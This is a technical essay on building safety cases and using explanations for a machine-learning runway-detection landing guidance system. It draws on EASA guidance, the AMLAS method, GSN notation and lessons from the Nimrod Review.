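An explanation reduces risk only if someone receives it, understands it, believes the right part of it and acts in time, whereas a redesign requires none of these steps during the flight. Explanation is therefore the weakest way to reduce risk in the last seconds of an approach, when a pilot has no time to interpret it. Luckcuck and colleagues similarly warn that too much detail can delay a decision at a critical moment.

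An explanation is also weak if it depends on the same evidence as the error. At the paved strip, a sentence telling the pilot which edges the network found would repeat the mistake. One of the design principles that Hobbs and Li list for the ground collision system is balanced transparency, which means that explanations of what a system perceives should neither lead to overtrust nor distract the user. An explanation is also a poor substitute for a simple automatic check. If the software already stores the runway's expected width of 30 metres, it should check the width itself instead of leaving the comparison to the pilot.

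Explanations are more useful to people who can choose a stronger mitigation. Developers who learn that the strip causes the error can add images or correct labels, and an operator can take the affected airports off its list. These measures take effect long before the approach, so the explanation's benefit no longer depends on the pilot's reaction.

EASA's guidance allows for networks that developers cannot fully explain. One of its four building blocks, AI safety risk mitigation, covers applicants who only partly meet the objectives for explainability or learning assurance. They can offset the remaining risk, for example by changing the system's architecture. A width check could thus compensate for an incomplete account of how the network finds corners.

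But EASA does not accept such measures to make up for an incomplete safety assessment or an incomplete description of the system and its users. An applicant who adds a monitor still has to identify the end users and their tasks. This rule does not cover the list of other people who need explanations, because that list belongs to the explainability objectives. An applicant could in principle leave mechanics or investigators off the list and argue that a monitor makes up for the omission. The authority should reject that argument, since a mechanic cannot learn from a monitor how to align the camera.

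## How explanations for each role enter a safety case

A risk assessment gives the manufacturer a list of hazards, mitigations and owners, but the manufacturer still has to show that the mitigations are good enough together. It does this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. If the use changes, for example because someone connects the landing guidance to an autopilot, the old case no longer applies.

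### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes a common structure for safety cases. The case starts with a top claim and divides each claim into sub-claims until evidence can support every one. The argument is the reason the sub-claims or the evidence establish the claim above them.

One claim in a safety case might be that the network finds the corners accurately at every approved airport. The evidence might be a test on 10,000 images, and the argument would be that these images resemble those the camera will take in service. The case may also rely on an unproven assumption, such as that nobody moves the camera after calibration.

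Counter-evidence can count against the claim itself or against the argument for it. Six errors in 100 approaches to one approved airport suggest that the claim is false. If a reviewer instead finds that the test images show the same airports as the training images, the claim may still be true, but the test no longer supports it.

Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has these main symbols:

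| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (rectangle) | A claim | The network meets its error limit |
| Strategy (parallelogram) | How the authors divide a claim | Argue separately for each type of runway |
| Solution (circle) | Evidence | The test report for runways with paved strips |
| Context (rounded rectangle) | Conditions or definitions that a claim depends on | Daylight, hard-surface runways |
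| Assumption (oval marked A) | Something the case takes as true | The camera is aligned |
| Justification (oval marked J) | Why a strategy or a piece of evidence is suitable | These types cover all approved runways |
| Small diamond under a goal or strategy | The authors still have to develop this part | No test report yet for grass beside wet asphalt |

Arrows lead from each claim down to whatever supports it. A reviewer can quickly spot a claim with nothing underneath, but has to read the test report to judge the quality of the evidence.

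### Where aviation uses safety cases

*Safety Cases* traces the explicit practice of writing safety cases to the nuclear industry. In British civil aviation, the CAA's *CAP 760 Guidance on the Conduct of Hazard Identification, Risk Assessment* (2010) explains how aerodromes and air traffic service providers should produce them. European rules require air traffic service providers to give a documented argument that a change to their systems meets its safety criteria. British military aviation projects use a safety case to apply for approvals from Ministry of Defence (MOD) safety authorities. Some drone operators also have to submit one, usually for higher-risk flights.

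Under EU law, by contrast, certification is recognition that a product, organisation or person complies with the applicable requirements (Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*). An applicant for civil aircraft certification shows compliance with each requirement, usually by following accepted standards. A team that meets the objectives of DO-178C does not have to argue why those objectives make software safe enough, because industry and authorities settled that question when they adopted the standard.

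Nobody has settled this yet for trained models. Lanzi and colleagues add that fault trees and similar methods from ARP4761, the standard for aircraft safety assessment, are unsuitable for analysing human performance and procedures. A safety case can combine a failure calculation, pilot trials and an airline's procedures in one argument. An applicant for the landing guidance system would not normally have to write a safety case, but could use one to show the authority how unfamiliar kinds of evidence fit together.

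### AMLAS, stage by stage

The best-known method for the trained part of a system is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). It is mainly for supervised learning with models that stay fixed in use. Each of its six stages ends with an argument pattern in GSN, which users fill in with their own claims and evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and counts 34 documents and other items of evidence that the process produces.

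1. **Scope.** Safety engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the trained component has to meet, taking account of backups and of the people who oversee it. Before they count on those people, they have to consider automation bias, the tendency to accept automatic output without checking it. An explanation enters the case here if the engineers rely on it. If they expect the pilot to catch misplaced corners, for example, they have to include the marked picture in the system description.
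2. **Requirements for the model.** The team turns the safety requirements into measurable ones, such as a maximum error in pixels for each corner. Performance and robustness requirements are compulsory. Interpretability belongs on the list only if the team can link it to a safety outcome. "Pilots can see when a marked corner lies off the runway" would qualify, but "the model is explainable" would not.
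3. **Data.** The team shows that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Labels deserve particular care: in one study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model made 30% fewer errors when three eye specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote. An attribution map that highlights a hangar can tell the team which images to add. Sensible-looking maps are not evidence that the data are complete.
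4. **Training.** The team justifies its choice of model and settings. For some medical predictions, a decision tree may be better than a neural network because doctors can follow its reasoning. No such simple model can find runway corners in photographs, so explanations mainly help the developers work out why a version failed its internal tests.
5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the model on data the developers have not seen, with an emphasis on difficult conditions. They can also use formal proofs. Where interpretability is a requirement, users may have to judge the explanations. For example, one system for diagnosing eye disease divides a scan into labelled regions before it suggests a diagnosis. Testers could show doctors this labelled scan without the diagnosis to find out whether they can interpret it. Similarly, testers could show pilots the marked pictures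 without the deviations and ask which corners are wrong.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the model, tests it in realistic scenarios and shows that the whole system stays safe when the model is wrong. It also keeps a log of erroneous behaviour, including errors it predicts from earlier tests. An entry that describes how paved strips mislead the network is an explanation that operators and investigators can use. The team repeats this stage for every update.

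AMLAS leaves two gaps that affect explanations. First, its pattern for the model's requirements has only an undeveloped branch for interpretability, though *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists a separate published pattern for interpretability. Second, AMLAS covers only the trained component, so the team has to argue elsewhere that pilots, operators and authorities will carry out their roles.

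### A fragment for the landing guidance system

The top claim is that misleading guidance is acceptably controlled. Each term needs a definition, which GSN would show as context. Guidance is misleading if it is more than 5 metres off to one side at 200 feet and the system gives no warning. "Acceptably controlled" means that a pilot follows misleading guidance at most once in 10 million flight hours, with one approach per hour. The case assumes that the camera is aligned. The strategy is to argue over the people whose decisions affect the hazard:

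| Sub-claim | Supporting evidence | A finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer:** on each approved type of runway, the network is wrong on at most 1 approach in 10,000, and the monitor catches 99% of the errors | About 30,000 test approaches per type without an error, and about 300 examples of wrong guidance that the monitor catches | Errors cluster at runways with paved strips, where the monitor misses them |
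| **Authority:** the approval covers only types of runway with adequate evidence | The reviewer's own comparison of the approved conditions with the test data | An approved type of runway appears in only 40 test approaches |
| **Pilot:** pilots notice misleading guidance in time to land by eye or go around | A simulator trial in which 59 typical pilots face an unannounced error and all respond in time | Several pilots follow the guidance below 200 feet, or the trial pilots knew about the error |
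| **Operator:** crews do not use the guidance where it is known to be unreliable | Flight records that match the list of forbidden airports | An airport adds a paved strip and crews go on using the guidance there |
| **Investigator:** after an accident, investigators can find out whether the guidance was misleading and why | An outside team replays a recorded approach and finds an error that the manufacturer planted | The replay produces different corners from the recording |

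The developer's claim requires evidence from 30,000 approaches to runways with paved strips. Few applicants could collect that many, so the practical way to keep the claim true is to exclude those runways from the approval.

If the pilot's claim fails, the top claim fails too, because the risk would still be ten times the limit without the pilot's corrections. If the investigator's claim fails, the next landing is no more dangerous, but people are less likely to find out why if the case is wrong. The manufacturer could reasonably keep the system in service while it repairs the recorder, but not while pilots are following wrong guidance to the ground.

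All five sub-claims could also be true while the top claim is false, for example if a mechanic has misaligned the camera. The case excludes this possibility only by assuming that the camera is aligned, so a full case would replace that assumption with a sixth sub-claim about maintenance.

EASA's worked example contains some of the evidence that the developer's claim needs. Daedalean's test images include runways absent from the training images, separate groups prepared the two sets, and nobody labelled the test images until the test phase. The example is weaker on recording. When storage is limited, it allows the system to record only its outputs, which rules out a replay, or to record only when the guidance disagrees with another sensor or the uncertainty is high.

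The example also concludes that the landing guidance needs no extra layer of protection, because the applicant can fully meet the other objectives. EASA uses such examples to test whether its objectives are practical and does not present them as complete assessments. In a real safety case, a reviewer should challenge the example's conclusion, because an applicant could produce every document EASA asks for without having tested the network on runways with paved strips.

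### Three uses of an explanation

An explanation can appear in a safety case as evidence about the model, as a mitigation in flight, or as an aid to people who review the argument. Each use needs its own test:

| Use | Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the model | Does the explanation correctly identify what the network relies on? | Change the suspected feature and see whether the corners move |
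| Mitigation in flight | Does it help pilots reject wrong guidance without rejecting right guidance? | Give pilots right and wrong guidance in a simulator, with and without the explanation |
| Review of the argument | Does it help reviewers find weak steps? | Give reviewers a case with planted flaws, with and without the explanation |

Suppose an attribution map correctly shows that the network relied on the outer edge of a paved strip. The map qualifies as evidence about the model, and the developers can use it to correct the labels. A pilot at 200 feet could do nothing with the same map, so it would fail as a mitigation.

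The marked picture could do the reverse. EASA calls it a "powerful explanation of the quality of the output", because accurate corners lead to accurate guidance. That is a good reason to display it, but the applicant still has to show that pilots notice inaccurate corners. Even if every pilot in a trial noticed them, the trial would not show why the network misplaces corners or how often.

An explanation can help reviewers even when it is false. Suppose a map wrongly highlights a hangar. A reviewer asks for tests at airports without hangars, and these tests happen to reveal the errors at paved strips. The map has improved the review, but the applicant cannot cite it as evidence of how the network works. Even a perfectly faithful list of 500 internal features may not help a reviewer who cannot tell which of them matter.

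Delseny and colleagues note that explanations can give confidence to an authority, but found in 2021 that concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct were still lacking. An applicant should therefore not report reviewers' confidence as if it were a test of the model.

General statements about explanation and safety often do not distinguish between these uses. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) describes a study of a model that predicts when an intensive care patient can come off a ventilator. Feature rankings and counterfactual examples were useful for checking safety at several stages of development. The paper concludes that explainability "strongly supports safety across diverse AI applications", but a study of development checks is not evidence that explanations help people who use such systems under time pressure.

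### The Nimrod Review

The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft was finished in 2005. On 2 September 2006, one of the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. All 14 people on board died.

The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate, and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. According to the review, the aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence's project team had drawn up the safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser (Haddon-Cave, 2009). According to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, the safety case cost more than £400,000 over nearly four years, and those involved widely assumed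 that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

That record was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Even a hypothetical 300,000 hours without such a fire would show only that the rate was very probably below one in 100,000 hours, a rate 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure on a large civil aeroplane. The aircraft were also getting older and flying more demanding missions, so the early years were a poor guide to the later ones.

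Haddon-Cave (2017) looked back at the Nimrod safety case in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers. The case left 40% of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The personnel and engineers at the Nimrods' home base had no part in writing it, and few knew it existed. The people responsible signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

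Haddon-Cave argues that many military safety cases had become self-fulfilling prophecies, because the people writing them set out to show that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. He warns that GSN can encourage this, since the diagram starts from the desired conclusion. He also describes diagrams yards long, whose complexity gave people false comfort.

Explanations of a trained model could make the problem worse. Suppose only 20% of the attribution maps for the landing guidance system highlight the runway. A report based on a thousand images could then show only the 200 reassuring maps, all of them real. A reviewer should ask for maps for randomly chosen images and for every known error.

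One accident cannot show how often safety cases fail, or whether another method would have revealed the fire risk. But studies cited in Sujan's (2016) cross-industry comparison also found a lack of evidence that safety cases are effective for regulatory oversight.

### Independent challenge

Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, but recommends renaming them "risk cases" so that authors don't assume the system is safe. He also cites Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, who says that a good case needs someone to develop it and someone with the skills to attack its assumptions.

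The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, so appointing one is not enough. People who challenge the landing guidance case need access to the images and the model, a budget for their own tests, and a task such as finding an approved runway where the guidance is misleading. The manufacturer can measure how thorough they are by planting flaws in a copy of the case. If the challengers find 6 of 10 planted flaws and 12 real ones, the case probably contains about 20 real flaws, 8 of which they missed. This estimate holds only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones.

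Independence can conflict with another lesson of the Review. Haddon-Cave blames outside consultants who had little practical knowledge of the aircraft, and wants the staff who operate and maintain it to have a major role in writing the case. For the landing guidance system, pilots and mechanics should help write the case because they know how people really use the display and replace cameras. Outsiders should look for flaws in it because they have no stake in its success.

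### Explicit counter-evidence

The table for the landing guidance system lists, for each sub-claim, a finding that would defeat it. If the manufacturer specifies these findings before the tests, it cannot easily explain away a bad result later. The manufacturer should also list failed tests in the safety case, including those of earlier versions. AMLAS already calls for a log of erroneous behaviour, which would supply much of this list.

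But the Nimrod safety case already contained open risks that counted against it, and people signed it off anyway. Each finding that would defeat a claim therefore needs a consequence and a person with the power to impose it. For example, if errors cluster at runways with paved strips, the manufacturer's safety manager tells operators within a day to stop using the guidance there, and the claim stays withdrawn until new tests support it. Authors can still avoid trouble by naming only findings they do not expect, so the independent reviewers should add others.

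### Updating from service data

Fuel leaks on Nimrods in the 1970s and 1980s did not cause alarm. Haddon-Cave found that safety cases for older military aircraft typically described the aircraft as it was designed, ignored its age, and were then left unused. If the owners of a safety case revised it with service data, they would at least have a regular occasion to check whether events like these leaks contradict its claims.

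For the landing guidance system, the manufacturer can link each sub-claim to a figure measured in service. For example, the errors that followed the hypothetical software update would defeat the developer's claim for runways with paved strips. If flight records show crews using the guidance at airports where it is forbidden, the operator's claim fails too. AMLAS includes a claim that the component keeps meeting its safety requirements in operation, but leaves the detailed argument and evidence to other guidance.

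Service data are most useful for correcting claims about frequent events, since a fleet would take far too long to confirm a limit of one in 10 million flight hours. The manufacturer can check the barriers much sooner, because every error the monitor catches and every wrong approach a pilot corrects tests part of the safety argument before anyone is hurt. It has to count these near misses as evidence of how often each barrier is needed, not as further proof that the system is safe.
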